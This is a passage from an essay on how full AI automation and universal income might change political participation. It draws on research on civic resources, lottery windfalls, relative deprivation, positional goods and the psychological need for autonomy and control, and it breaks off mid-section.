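Each *b* measures how much more active people are when they have one more unit of that resource and the same amount of everything else. But politics also teaches people to run meetings, so their skills could be a result of their activity. To deal with such problems, Brady and his co-authors used two-stage least squares. This method first predicts the doubtful variable from characteristics that political activity is unlikely to have changed, then uses the prediction in the equation instead of the reported value. They found that resources still had powerful effects on overall activity. The method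 depends on the assumption that those characteristics affect activity only through the doubtful variable, which nobody can fully check.

Different political activities need different resources. Wikisum's *Brady, Verba, and Schlozman*, a set of graduate students' notes, reports that income strongly predicts political donations but is irrelevant to whether people give their time. Civic skills matter more than political interest for giving time, and interest matters more than resources for voting. The notes also report that the poorest people have more free time than others, but that income and free time are otherwise almost unrelated, so free time can't explain why the rich are more active.

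Some jobs teach far more civic skills than others. A manager may give a presentation every week, while a cleaner may never attend a meeting. If paid work ended, the manager's children would therefore miss out on a good deal of political training, far more than the cleaner's children would. Participation might become more equal simply because the most active people did less.

### What full automation would change

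Suppose AI systems do all the work and everyone receives a generous income. The table applies the resource model to someone who grows up in that society and never has a job.

| Ingredient | Change | Voting | Giving money | Giving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Much more | Slightly up | No change | Up |
| Money | More | Little change | Up | No change |
| Civic skills | Less practice | Slightly down | Little change | Down |
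| Invitations | None from colleagues or unions | Down | Down | Down |
| Interest in politics | Unknown | Either way | Either way | Either way |

The model predicts with some confidence that people will donate more, but whether they will vote more or give more time depends on which changes are larger. The woman in the running example would find it easier to take part than her daughter would, because she had a job until nine years ago and may still remember how to organise a petition.

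The row on invitations may matter more than its place in the table suggests. In a field experiment in New Haven in 1998, Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that a visit from a canvasser raised turnout by about 9 percentage points among the people it reached. Telephone calls had no detectable effect. Jan Leighley and Jonathan Nagler later found that the decline of American unions had reduced turnout more among people on low and middle incomes than among the rich. An AI system could invite every citizen to every meeting at almost no cost, but the New Haven calls suggest that an invitation works partly because another person took the trouble to deliver it. (A call-centre script from 1998 is admittedly a poor guide to what a modern AI system could do.)

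Clubs, churches and schools could also replace some of the practice people lost with their jobs. People with free time might join more of these organizations or set up new ones, and some members would get practice chairing meetings.

Who takes part in politics also depends on how a society shares out the remaining work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's point that 40% unemployment and a three-day week for everyone involve about the same number of working hours. The political effects would be very different. With 40% unemployment, two-fifths of people would lose their colleagues and their practice at meetings, while the rest would gain no time. A three-day week would let everyone keep the workplace and gain two free days a week. This reasoning fits Robert Putnam's finding in *Bowling Alone* (2000)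 that American women with part-time jobs were more involved in their communities than those who worked full-time or had no job.

### More money with the same life

Studies of windfalls come closest to changing only the money row of the table. One such study began in 1993, when researchers started following children in rural western North Carolina, some of them American Indian. Halfway through the study, a casino opened on the Eastern Cherokee reservation. All adult members of the tribe became eligible for a share of the profits whether or not they had jobs, as Brookings' *A story from this American Indian reservation has important lessons* explains. In the early years, a share was worth about $4,000 a year. Neighbours outside the tribe received nothing, so they could serve as a comparison group.

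Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, used public records to see who had voted. The payments had no effect on whether parents voted, whatever their initial income, but they made children from initially poorer families more likely to vote as adults. The published version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), points out that the result for parents contradicts current models of voting.

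The payments gave the parents more money but left their schooling and habits unchanged, while their children grew up in different conditions. In earlier work on the same families, Akee and others had found that children from the poorest households completed about one more year of education if their parents received the payments. This is what we would expect under the resource model if money affects voting mainly by paying for the conditions in which people acquire skills. Ojeda (2018) similarly argues that there are separate participation gaps by present income and by economic background, and that the size of each changes over a lifetime.

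However, the study covers only voting in US elections, not elections for the tribe's own council, which has a say over casino revenue. The findings on Alaska's dividend suggest that people watch whoever controls their payment. Cherokee parents may have become more active in tribal politics, which North Carolina's voting records would not show.

Lotteries provide much larger samples and sums. In *Pocketbook Politics*, Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024) studied more than 400,000 Swedish players who had won about a billion dollars in total. Chance decides who wins a large prize, so comparing winners with similar players who won little or nothing should isolate the effect of the money. The table shows the effect of an extra $100,000.

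| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of $100,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted in a national election | 90.6% | +0.1 points | −0.4 to +0.6 |
| Voted in a European election | 54.1% | −0.6 points | −1.5 to +0.2 |
| Stood for political office | 2.1% | −0.1 points | −0.3 to +0.1 |

Turnout did not rise even in European elections, where it had plenty of room to go up, whereas national turnout may already have been too high to rise much. Across the Swedish population, turnout in European elections climbs from about 25% at the bottom of the income scale to about 80% at the top. Brännlund and his co-authors conclude that economic resources in themselves do not explain why the rich vote more.

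The money did not make people withdraw from politics either. Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?* reports that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives many years later. If satisfaction led people to leave politics to others, these records should show some sign of it. The only hint is the slight fall in European turnout, which could easily be due to chance.

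Norwegian winners reacted a little more. In *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout*, Geys and Sørensen (2025) found that a win in the two years before an election raised turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The median prize was 250,000 kroner (about $25,000), enough to move a typical person up three or four tenths of the income scale. People that far apart on the scale differ in turnout by 9.2 to 13.4 points, so the money itself accounts for roughly an eighth to a fifth of the gap. The effect came largely from people aged 66 and over, and Geys and Sørensen suggest that extra money helps some elderly people keep voting.

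The Norwegian and Swedish results conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian effect disappeared for wins more than two years before an election. The Swedish study had turnout records for only a few elections, so its first record of whether someone who played in 1997 voted might be from 2010, when any brief effect would have worn off.

Swedish lottery winners mostly kept working, so they are good evidence of how money affects people but tell us little about life without jobs. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, estimated that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced lifetime earnings by only about 11 cents. The winners whose income most resembled that of the woman in the example received monthly instalments of $1,400 to $7,000 for between ten and fifty years, but nearly everyone they knew still had a job.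 Neither their prizes nor the American cash payments described earlier changed the society around the recipients.

### Free time without a job

Unemployment also changes the other rows of the table, usually for the worse. Steven Rosenstone argued in *Economic Adversity and Voter Turnout* (1982) that people in financial trouble are too busy getting by to attend to politics, and found that unemployment and poverty lowered turnout in the United States. The large turnout gap between employed and unemployed voters in Finland, mentioned earlier, is consistent with this. If Rosenstone's account is right, generous provision should solve most of the problem, because unemployed people would have free time without money worries.

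Later research suggests that money worries only partly explain why unemployed people vote less. Erdem Aytaç, Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2020) found that being unemployed reduces turnout most when few other people are unemployed. They attribute this to psychology. When unemployment is low, politicians ignore it, and jobless people tend to blame themselves and withdraw. When it is high, opposition politicians blame the government, and anger brings some of the unemployed to the polls. Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky had found in 2014 that American turnout rises when the unemployment rate does.

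If machines had replaced almost everyone, few people would have reason to feel like personal failures. The first years of mass automation might then bring a lot of political anger, especially if support arrived late. It is much less clear whether people would stay angry once the payments were generous and nobody remembered having a job, because political mobilization depends on a grievance that politicians can use.

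Retirement is a more encouraging comparison. Retired people have free time, most have a secure income, and few people think less of them for not working. They also vote at high rates. In the 2020 American presidential election, about 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 reported voting, compared with about 51% of those aged 18 to 24.

Pensioners have had a whole working life to get into the habit of voting. They also move house less often than the young, and governments control their pensions. Comparing age groups can't separate these influences from the effect of retirement. A population that had never worked would have similar income and leisure to pensioners, but as little work experience as school-leavers.

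Housewives offer another comparison, because they were out of paid work for most of their adult lives. Kristi Andersen (1975) found that almost all of the growth in American women's political activity between 1952 and 1972 came from women with jobs outside the home, who by the end of that period took part about as much as men. Housewives, who lived on someone else's wages, did not keep pace. We would expect this if people gain skills and invitations to take part in politics through work. But women who took jobs may already have been more interested in public life, and housewives with several children did not have much free time.

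### Marienthal

The best-known study of people with no work to fill their time comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people near Vienna. Its textile factory closed around the start of the Great Depression, and roughly three-quarters of the families had no one in work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the study in 1933.

Marienthal had been a lively place politically, but its people read and argued less once they were unemployed and had all day to do both. Loans from the workers' library fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The main Social Democratic newspaper lost 60% of its subscribers in the village, despite offering the unemployed a cheap rate, while a lighter paper from the same party lost only 27%. Party membership fell by about a third. When the researchers asked men to write down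 how they had spent the day, many could hardly account for the hours.

The villagers stopped reading even though library books were free, so lack of money was not the reason. Unlimited time evidently does not lead to political activity by itself, although the time row of the table might suggest that it does.

It is hard to draw lessons about abundance from Marienthal because its people were desperately poor. Some were hungry, and some children went without proper shoes in winter. In the study, morale closely followed income. Families the researchers called "unbroken" had 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, while resigned families had 30, despairing families 25 and apathetic ones 19. The causes could partly run the other way, since a family in despair may manage its affairs badly, but the pattern makes it very hard to blame idleness alone. Nobody knows how the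 villagers would have behaved if they had been out of work but well off.

### Activity in defence of comfort

In *The Culture of Contentment* (1992), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith described comfortable people as politically active. He thought American politics had come to serve a contented majority of those who voted, though not a majority of all adults. These people believed they deserved what they had. They regarded government as a burden, except when it paid their pensions, rescued their banks or bought weapons. They preferred doing nothing about distant dangers to paying for a remedy now. Poorer people did the unpleasant work and mostly did not vote.

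Galbraith's majority demands control mainly as a veto. Its members act when somebody threatens their comfort, as the pensioners did over Medicare in 1988. An administration that left their comfort alone might hear very little from them, even if it made every other decision without consulting them.

The Swedish lottery winners support half of his argument. In a survey of 3,362 players, winners of larger prizes were more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. The shift was small, at 0.044 standard deviations per $100,000, and it seemed to fade as winners spent the money, as one would expect if they were protecting it. Their views on redistribution in general and on the size of government did not detectably change. But their stronger opposition to the three taxes did not lead them to vote or stand for office more often. Sweden had already abolished those taxes by the time of the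 survey, and the winners might have been more politically active if a government had been about to bring them back.

Galbraith's account also depends on a discontented minority whose claims, if met, would leave the majority with less. If AI systems did the unpleasant work and everybody lived well, the majority would have nobody to exclude, at least from material goods, but they would still have a reason to watch whoever could cut the payments.

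### Whether only relative resources count

All the windfall studies share an important limitation. Only some people received money, so they became richer than their neighbours as well as richer than before. Abundance would make everyone richer together, which might have no effect if only a person's position relative to others matters.

Rosenstone and Hansen, in *Mobilization, Participation, and Democracy in America* (1993), argue that the wealthy are more active in politics because they can more easily afford to be, which would suggest that a richer country should be more active too. Yet Wikisum's *Rosenstone and Hansen* notes that American participation peaked in the 1960s, dipped in the 1970s and recovered in the 1980s, while income and education rose steadily. Turnout in the United States is also no higher than it was in the late nineteenth century, even though people have more free time.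 By Tabarrok's calculation, annual working hours have fallen from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800.

Norman Nie, Jane Junn and Kenneth Stehlik-Barry (1996) argued that schooling makes people politically active largely by ranking them. A degree moves its holder closer to the centre of social networks, where politicians and organisers look for help, and only a limited number of people can be near the centre. Suppose a campaign has enough volunteers to approach 1,000 of a town's 10,000 residents, and it picks those who seem most likely to agree to help. If everybody's income and schooling double, the campaign will still approach 1,000 people, and probably the same ones.

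The argument that only relative skills matter is more convincing for activities with limited room than for voting, which any number of people can do. A town council has a fixed number of seats, and an official can read only so many letters, though an AI system could read them all. If the argument is right, losing the workplace as a training ground need not reduce political activity, because everyone would lose it together.

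Invitations to take part in politics, however, can become rarer for everybody at once. Rosenstone and Hansen attributed about half of the fall in American turnout after the 1960s to parties and other organisations contacting fewer people. In a society without jobs, unions would have no members to mobilise, and employers would no longer bring people together. Parties would still have a reason to canvass voters, provided that votes could still put them in office and office was still worth having.

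## Relative deprivation and status when everyone is well off

A person's rank may have a lot to do with whether she is discontented, even if it has little to do with whether she takes part in politics. Abundance would make nearly everyone better off than their grandparents, but few people judge their lives by that standard. If people resent having less than those around them, a society could end poverty and still have many angry citizens. They might demand a share in government, but they might also demand more money or somebody's downfall.

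### Resentment by comparison

The term relative deprivation comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War, led by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer. His team found that military policemen, who rarely rose in rank, were happier about promotion than men in the Air Corps, who rose quickly. Pettigrew (2015), in *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, recounts Stouffer's explanation that soldiers compared themselves with the men they saw every day. A military policeman saw peers who hadn't risen either, while an airman knew many men who had been promoted ahead of him. Stouffer came up with this explanation after seeing the results and never measured the comparisons, so his surveys suggested the theory but didn't test it.

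The British sociologist W. G. Runciman made the idea more exact in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966). In the summary by Rose (2006), in *Social Comparisons and Social Order*, a person is relatively deprived of something if four conditions hold:

- She does not have it.
- She sees that others have it, or that she herself had it once or might have it later.
- She wants it.
- She thinks it feasible that she should have it.

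The woman in the running example has no say over the AI systems that run her country, and she may know that a few people do. But if she thinks she has no realistic chance of getting a say, she does not meet Runciman's last condition and so is not relatively deprived. She would then not resent the administration, though she would be resigned rather than content. Later psychologists would also require her to think the difference unfair and feel angry about it, since people can notice that others have more and believe those others deserve it.

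Runciman also distinguished personal deprivation from group deprivation. A nurse who thinks she earns too little compared with the nurse on the next ward feels personally deprived. If she thinks nurses earn too little compared with doctors, she feels deprived as a member of a group. She can deal with the personal grievance alone, by asking for a rise or moving to another hospital, but neither would raise nurses' pay relative to doctors'. Group deprivation should therefore be the better predictor of strikes and protests.

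*A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* (Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, 2012) combined the research on these predictions. Smith's team found more than 860 studies and discarded about three-quarters, mostly because the original researchers had never asked people directly about a comparison. The remaining 210 studies covered 186,073 people. The average correlation between deprivation and its supposed effects was only 0.106, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For collective behaviour, such as strikes, riots and petitions, it was 0.148 (Pettigrew later gave 0.153).

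The correlation was larger in better-designed tests. These asked about feelings of resentment or unfairness, used reliable questions, and matched group deprivation with group behaviour. Pettigrew gives these figures for collective behaviour:

| Tests of collective behaviour | Number of tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three improvements | 9 | 0.065 |
| Feelings and group comparisons, less reliable questions | 23 | 0.211 |
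| All three improvements | 18 | 0.234 |

A correlation of 0.23 between feeling deprived and protesting indicates a real tendency with many exceptions. If half of a population felt deprived and half took part in protests, it would mean that about 62% of the deprived took part, compared with 38% of the rest.

The evidence that group comparisons in particular lead to protest is weaker than it appears from the table. Among tests that measured feelings, the correlation with collective behaviour was 0.20 for comparisons between whole groups and 0.16 for comparisons between oneself and a member of another group, a difference that chance could explain. Nearly all the data also come from surveying people only once, so some people may have gone on a march first and come to feel deprived there.

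### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch gave a reason why comparison might matter more as people get richer. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he pointed out that some goods, which he called positional goods, stay scarce however much an economy produces because their value depends on other people having less of them. In the book's first part, *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he counted social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions among the desires that growth cannot satisfy.

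Suppose a town has 100 households and ten houses by a lake, and every household would pay up to three times its yearly income for one. The tenth-richest household earns $110,000 and can bid $330,000, while the eleventh earns $100,000 and can bid $300,000. The ten richest households get the houses for a little over $300,000 each.

Now every income rises tenfold. The eleventh household can bid $3 million, but the tenth can bid $3.3 million, so the same ten households live by the lake and the price is a little over $3 million. Cars, which factories can make in any number, still cost $30,000. For the eleventh household, a car now costs 3% of a year's income instead of 30%, but a lake house still costs just over three years' income, more than the household can bid.

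If every household instead received the same payment and wanted the lake houses equally, they would all bid the same amount. Somebody would have to choose another rule for allocating the houses, such as a lottery, a waiting list or leaving them with the present owners and their heirs. People would have a reason to want a say in that rule, even though none was short of money.

Hirsch's critics think he made too much of such cases. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders*, argues that it is a fallacy to claim that growth only pushes up the price of scarce positional goods. Growth has also given people antibiotics, which help a patient just as much when her neighbours have them too. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are inherently limited but finds Hirsch needlessly gloomy about it. Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*,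 thinks competition for good locations spreads the benefits of growth, whereas Hirsch saw it as waste.

These objections weaken Hirsch's pessimism about growth in general, but under abundance the things growth can supply would be cheap for everybody, so much of what people still wanted would be things that stay scarce. High office is one of them, because a country has one prime minister however rich it is. People who wanted rank would still fight over the offices, but those who wanted a share in control could in principle get it, since every adult can have a vote.

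### The tunnel effect

People can welcome others' gains when they expect to gain soon themselves. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) compares a growing economy to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. A driver stuck in the left lane cheers up when the right lane starts to move, because he expects his turn to come soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, he suspects foul play and may eventually cross the double line. Hirschman called the initial pleasure the tunnel effect, and described people's tolerance of inequality during a boom as "like a credit that falls due at a certain date".

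Hirschman's best evidence came from a 1961 survey in the shanty towns of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half of the residents surveyed said their own situation had got worse over five years, and another three in ten said it had stayed much the same. Yet most thought the growth of industry had benefited people like them, usually because friends or other Brazilians had found jobs. The survey illustrates the hopeful phase fairly well. The angry phase is harder to document, though Hirschman mentions Mexico, where observers credited a "hope factor" with keeping the peace until the protests and massacre of 1968.

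To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a worker's satisfaction equals her income, plus 10 times her chance of a 10-unit rise, minus 0.3 for every unit by which her neighbour's income exceeds hers.

| Situation | Her income | Her chance of a rise | Neighbour's income | Her satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is moving | 10 | 10% | 10 | 11.0 |
| The neighbour gets ahead and she expects to follow | 10 | 50% | 20 | 12.0 |
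| She gives up hope | 10 | 0% | 20 | 7.0 |
| The state pays her 4 units | 14 | 0% | 20 | 12.2 |
| The neighbour gets further ahead | 14 | 0% | 40 | 6.2 |

The fourth row resembles a boom in which most people receive payments but have no prospects, a version of what the political scientist Andy Hall calls "jobless prosperity". In this example the payment more than makes up for her lost hope, until the gap widens again. If the weight on the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.3, her satisfaction in the last row would be 11.4, and she would have little to complain about. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much people mind the gap, and nobody knows how much they would mind it in a society without jobs.

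In an ordinary boom, people can take a neighbour's new job as a sign that employers are hiring. The growing fortune of someone who owned AI systems would give them no such sign, because the owner would not need their work. The tunnel effect would therefore be weak from the start, unless people could expect to become owners themselves. But if their payments rose every year, they would be getting richer too, only more slowly. Whether they became angry would depend on whether they saw a larger payment as getting ahead.

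Runciman and Hirschman seem to disagree about whether hopelessness makes people resentful. For Runciman, people don't feel deprived of something they think is out of reach, whereas the drivers in Hirschman's traffic jam are furious because they have stopped expecting to move. They can both be right if the drivers lost a hope they had good reason to hold, while Runciman's people never had one. In that case, the generation that lost its careers to machines would be the dangerous one, and their grandchildren, who had never expected to become anything in particular, might be much calmer.

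Hirschman also noticed that people who gain wealth can stay rebellious for a long time if the established elite still excludes them from other kinds of standing. Abundance could put a whole population in this position, with plenty of money but no way to take part in decisions. The comparison is loose, however, because people who live on a payment may not believe, as a self-made merchant does, that they have earned admission.

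The theory has not held up well in tests on whole countries. In 1962, James Davies argued that revolutions happen when a long period of improvement falters, which is close to Tocqueville's account of rising expectations. David Snyder and Charles Tilly looked for this pattern in collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 and did not find it. Pettigrew objects that national statistics can't test a theory about what individuals feel. He is right, but for the same reason, the revolutions in Russia and Egypt that Davies cited offer the theory only limited support.

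The Carnegie Endowment (2011) used the tunnel analogy to explain the Occupy Wall Street protests, comparing them to a riot that breaks out in a traffic jam after police let a few selected cars leave by a special path. This applies the analogy to a rich country, but its population was hardly comfortable, since about 9% of the American workforce was unemployed at the time.

### Salaries, regions and social standing

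Learning what colleagues earn can make people with decent jobs less satisfied. In an experiment published in 2012, the economists David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez told a random selection of University of California staff about a Californian newspaper's website that listed state employees' salaries, then surveyed them and their colleagues. Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, those who had heard about the site were less satisfied with their pay and their work, and their rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap. People above the median were no happier after hearing about it.

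The dissatisfied employees also became more likely to say they would look for another job, which in Hirschman's terms is exit. The woman in the example has no employer to leave. A population that can't exit might turn to voice instead, or it might just put up with the comparison, and the experiment can't show which.

Comparisons between groups can also contribute to civil war. In 2011, Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local economic output. They found that in very unequal countries, groups much poorer or much richer than the national average had been more likely to fight civil wars since the end of the Cold War than groups near the average. The finding about richer groups is more relevant here. Slovenia and Croatia, for instance, were the most prosperous republics of Yugoslavia when they declared independence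 in 1991, so being richer than their neighbours had not made them indifferent to who governed them.

Still, a region's output does not measure how its people felt. Cederman and his co-authors also found more conflict among groups without a share in national government, so some of these wars may have been about exclusion from power rather than money. Most of the countries in the data were also far from abundance.

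In a 2017 article on 20 developed democracies, Noam Gidron and Peter Hall reported that people who placed themselves lower on a ladder of social status were more likely to vote for parties of the populist right. They also found that the relative status of men without a university education had fallen since 1987 in many of these countries, even as the countries became richer. These findings are correlations, and such parties may encourage their voters to feel looked down on. But the results suggest that a loss of standing can have political effects even where average income is rising.

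### From a grievance about rank to a demand for a say

Many grievances about rank never become political. Smith and colleagues distinguish envy from resentment. Envy is a private and sometimes shameful feeling directed at the person who has more, while resentment is shared in public and directed at the system that produced the difference. Someone who envies a relative's house is unlikely to take political action over it.

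People also tend to compare themselves with those near them. Runciman concluded from a 1962 survey that this was why British workers tolerated so much inequality. As late as 1999, people in a British survey cited by Rose guessed that the chairman of a large company earned about £125,000 a year, when the real figure was £555,000. They guessed £9,000 for a shop assistant, which was close to the actual £10,300. They thought the chairman should earn £75,000, so they already disapproved of a gap much smaller than the real one.

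If ignorance of others' wealth keeps people calm, publishing the incomes of AI owners could provoke unrest, much as news about subsidies made poorer Algerians readier to protest. But Rose also describes a 1979 study by Martin Harrop, which found that people who compared themselves with a narrow range of others were no more satisfied than people who compared more widely. Harrop thought it mattered more whether people's own finances had improved over the past few years. By that reasoning, an administration could calm people by steadily raising their payments, without hiding anybody's wealth.

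Wider comparisons don't necessarily cause resentment either. Television shows people how the very rich live, and Rose reports research in which half of British households with incomes above £50,000 said they couldn't afford everything they really needed. He notes that they seemed to respond by wanting more for themselves. This is evidence that comfortable people still want a higher standard of living, but not that they want to govern.

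Having many separate rankings might greatly reduce rivalry in a society. Only 10% of people can be in the top tenth of a single ranking, but with ten unrelated rankings, such as chess, gardening and choral singing, about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would be in the top tenth of at least one. People with free time could invent as many rankings as they liked, and AI systems could help them find rivals of similar ability. But this would only help if people cared about the rankings in which they did well. And if a few people could close the chess club or build on the gardens, everyone else would still have a reason to resent their greater power.

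When grievances about rank enter politics, they often take forms that have little to do with sharing control. In the tests Pettigrew reports, group deprivation correlated at 0.32 with attitudes such as prejudice, compared with 0.211 for collective behaviour in tests of similar design. In the 1960s, he and Reeve Vanneman found that white Americans who felt their group was deprived were more likely to vote for George Wallace, the segregationist candidate for president. Later surveys in Western Europe found that people who felt deprived paid less attention to politics than others and were less confident that they could influence it. Such people may want higher payments, or a leader who promises to restore their group's rank above another, more than they want a share in decisions.

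Pettigrew quotes a hypothesis by the sociologist Robin Williams about when group deprivation leads to sustained protest. The group must suddenly feel deprived, above all of prestige and political power. It must also be large and united, with considerable power that it gained recently, and the authorities must look weak or divided. People who lived on payments would be numerous, and losing their careers might feel sudden. But they would be losing power rather than gaining it, and an administration with automated police might never look weak. On this account, deprivation makes people angry, but they need some leverage before they act on that anger together.

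### Machines or their owners

People don't usually feel outranked by a tool, so they may not feel humiliated by an AI system that does everything better than they do. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, and players still care intensely about their standing among other humans.

In 2019, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that most people preferred workers in general to be replaced by other people rather than by robots. When people imagined losing their own job, more of them preferred a robot to take it, because that threatened their sense of worth less than being replaced by a person. These were mostly answers about imagined events, and the participants lived in a world where most people still had jobs.

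People might feel differently about a machine that had authority over them. The woman could resent having to ask an AI system for permission to move house even if she didn't envy its skill at medicine. If AI systems also received land or electricity that people had asked for, she might come to see humans as a group that gets less than it deserves. But she would first have to think of the systems as having interests of their own. If she saw them as somebody's property, she would probably blame the owners.

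Resentment of the owners' wealth is easier to remove than a wish for control, because a government could share that wealth equally and still give the woman no say in what the systems did.

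## The need for autonomy and control

If people need control the way they need company, no payment will remove the need, however equally a government shares the wealth. Psychologists have claimed something close to this for about fifty years. But most of their evidence is about control over one's own life, and it takes several further steps to conclude that people want a share in government.

### Endorsing what one does

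The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built the leading theory of such needs, self-determination theory. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they argue that everyone is born with psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, and must satisfy all three to flourish. Competence means being effective at what one does, and relatedness means caring about others and feeling that they care in return. Autonomy means acting willingly, in a way one endorses. Unlike Maslow's higher needs, all three matter throughout life.

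Self-determination theory focuses more on the kind of motivation people have than on the amount. Deci and Ryan (2008) contrast autonomous motivation, where people act with a full sense of volition, with controlled motivation, where they feel pressured towards a particular outcome. Two students may revise for the same number of hours, one because she likes chemistry and the other because her father will shout at her if she doesn't. The theory predicts that the first will do better and feel better.

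Autonomy in this sense differs from power. A nun who sincerely vows obedience is highly autonomous, even though her abbess decides when she gets up. A prime minister who dreads every poll and does what his donors want has a lot of power but little autonomy. In *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2022) list "empowerment" as a synonym for the theory, which makes autonomy and power easy to confuse. The woman in the running example could satisfy all three needs by restoring old clocks with friends, without influencing any public decision.

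A person could satisfy her need for autonomy even while somebody else decides for her. In 1999 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave children in San Francisco anagrams to solve. Anglo-American children did best when they chose the puzzles themselves, but Asian-American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen. This fits the theory if the children trusted their mothers' choice and made it their own. People might come to endorse an AI system's choices in the same way if they trusted it as much.

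Researchers measure the needs with questionnaires. The most widely used one has 24 statements, eight for each need, which people rate from 1 to 5. The autonomy statements are roughly about whether people feel free in what they do and whether their days feel like a chain of obligations, and none is about laws or votes. The people of a country could therefore lose all collective control without any change in their autonomy score, unless the loss made daily life feel forced.

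The needs seem to matter in very different cultures. In samples from Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, satisfying each need contributed separately to well-being, and people who said they cared little about a need benefited from having it met as much as those who cared a lot. So a population that never asks for autonomy may still suffer without it.

The benefit does not depend on material security either. In 2015, Beiwen Chen and colleagues studied young South Africans in unsafe surroundings and Chinese adults on low incomes, and found that need satisfaction was associated with well-being even after accounting for how safe people felt. In 2011, Louis Tay and Ed Diener reported more mixed results from polls in 123 countries. Food, shelter and money were most closely tied to how people rated their lives as a whole, while a lack of autonomy was linked mainly to negative feelings such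 as sadness and worry. These findings are mostly correlations, and cheerful people may simply feel freer. Still, they count against the idea that material provision could replace autonomy, or that only comfortable people need autonomy.

### Nursing homes

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran a famous experiment on control in a Connecticut nursing home. They suspected that residents were frail partly because they had nothing left to decide. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) describes how one group heard a talk about their responsibility for themselves and received some choices to make and a plant to look after. The other group heard that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants. The first group became more alert and active and reported greater well-being.

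Langer and Rodin's 1976 experiment was much weaker than its fame suggests. The World Database of Happiness, in its entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, records 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%. The researchers also assigned the treatments by floor, giving choices to residents on the fourth and care to those on the second, so a kinder nurse on the fourth floor could have produced the same result.

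Eighteen months later Rodin and Langer reported that fewer people had died on the floor with choices. The counts were 7 of 47 residents (15%) against 13 of 44 (30%). They later published a correction, because they had miscalculated the test statistic. It fell from 3.14 to 1.74, which gives a p-value of about 0.08, as the psychologist Christopher Green pointed out on a mailing list for psychology teachers. McKelvie (2014), replying there, thought the rest of the two studies respectable and the deaths only a small part of the outcomes. That is fair to the original experiment, but the deaths are the reason most people have heard of it. The correction itself calls for "a more cautious interpretation", in the words that McKnight's, a trade publication, quotes in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*

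Richard Schulz also published a similar experiment in 1976. Students visited residents of a retirement home for about two months. Some residents decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Others had no say but knew in advance when a visitor would come, a third group got visits at random, and a fourth got none. Residents who controlled the visits did better than those who got random visits or none, but so did those who only had notice. This finding is convenient for an AI administration, which could tell people in advance about everything it will do without giving them any say in it.

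Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for the next few years after the students stopped coming. The two groups that had gained declined steeply, while the other two stayed much the same. Each group had only about ten people, too few to prove much. But if the pattern is real, taking control away from people who have had it can leave them worse off than people who never had any. The woman in the example once had a job and a vote that counted, so she might be harmed in a way that her daughter would not be.

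### What people pay to keep a decision

Nursing-home residents may value choosing a film because they get the one they want. To find out whether people value deciding for its own sake, researchers have to remove that benefit. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced a way to do this.

A participant, the principal, can make a decision herself or let another participant, the agent, make it. Whoever decides picks one of two projects and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Higher effort costs more. The principal states the project and effort she would choose, and the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate the decision. At that level she should be indifferent between deciding and delegating.

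The researchers then turn her answers into two lotteries without telling her. In an example with realistic payoffs, she would choose an effort of 50 herself and would delegate if the agent's effort were at least 40:

| Lottery | If the project succeeds | If it fails | Smallest sure sum she would accept instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| From keeping the decision | 195 points (50% chance) | 75 points | 140 points |
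| From delegating it | 190 points (40% chance) | 100 points | 160 points |

She was indifferent between deciding and delegating, so if she cared only about payoffs, the two lotteries should be worth the same to her. But the lottery from delegating is worth 20 points more. She required those extra 20 points to give up the decision, so making it herself was worth 20 points to her, apart from the payoffs.

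Bartling and colleagues' Swiss participants valued the delegation lotteries about 17% more, on average, than the control lotteries. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) repeated the experiment with students in France and Japan and found premiums of 13% to 25%. Of its 274 principals, 89% valued the delegation lotteries more on average.

They also wanted to know what people were paying for. In one version the agent was a person. In another it was a computer program, so the principal had nobody to dominate and nobody to be free from. In a third, the program decided on behalf of a passive person whose payoff depended on the result. Subtracting one premium from another gives the value of each motive:

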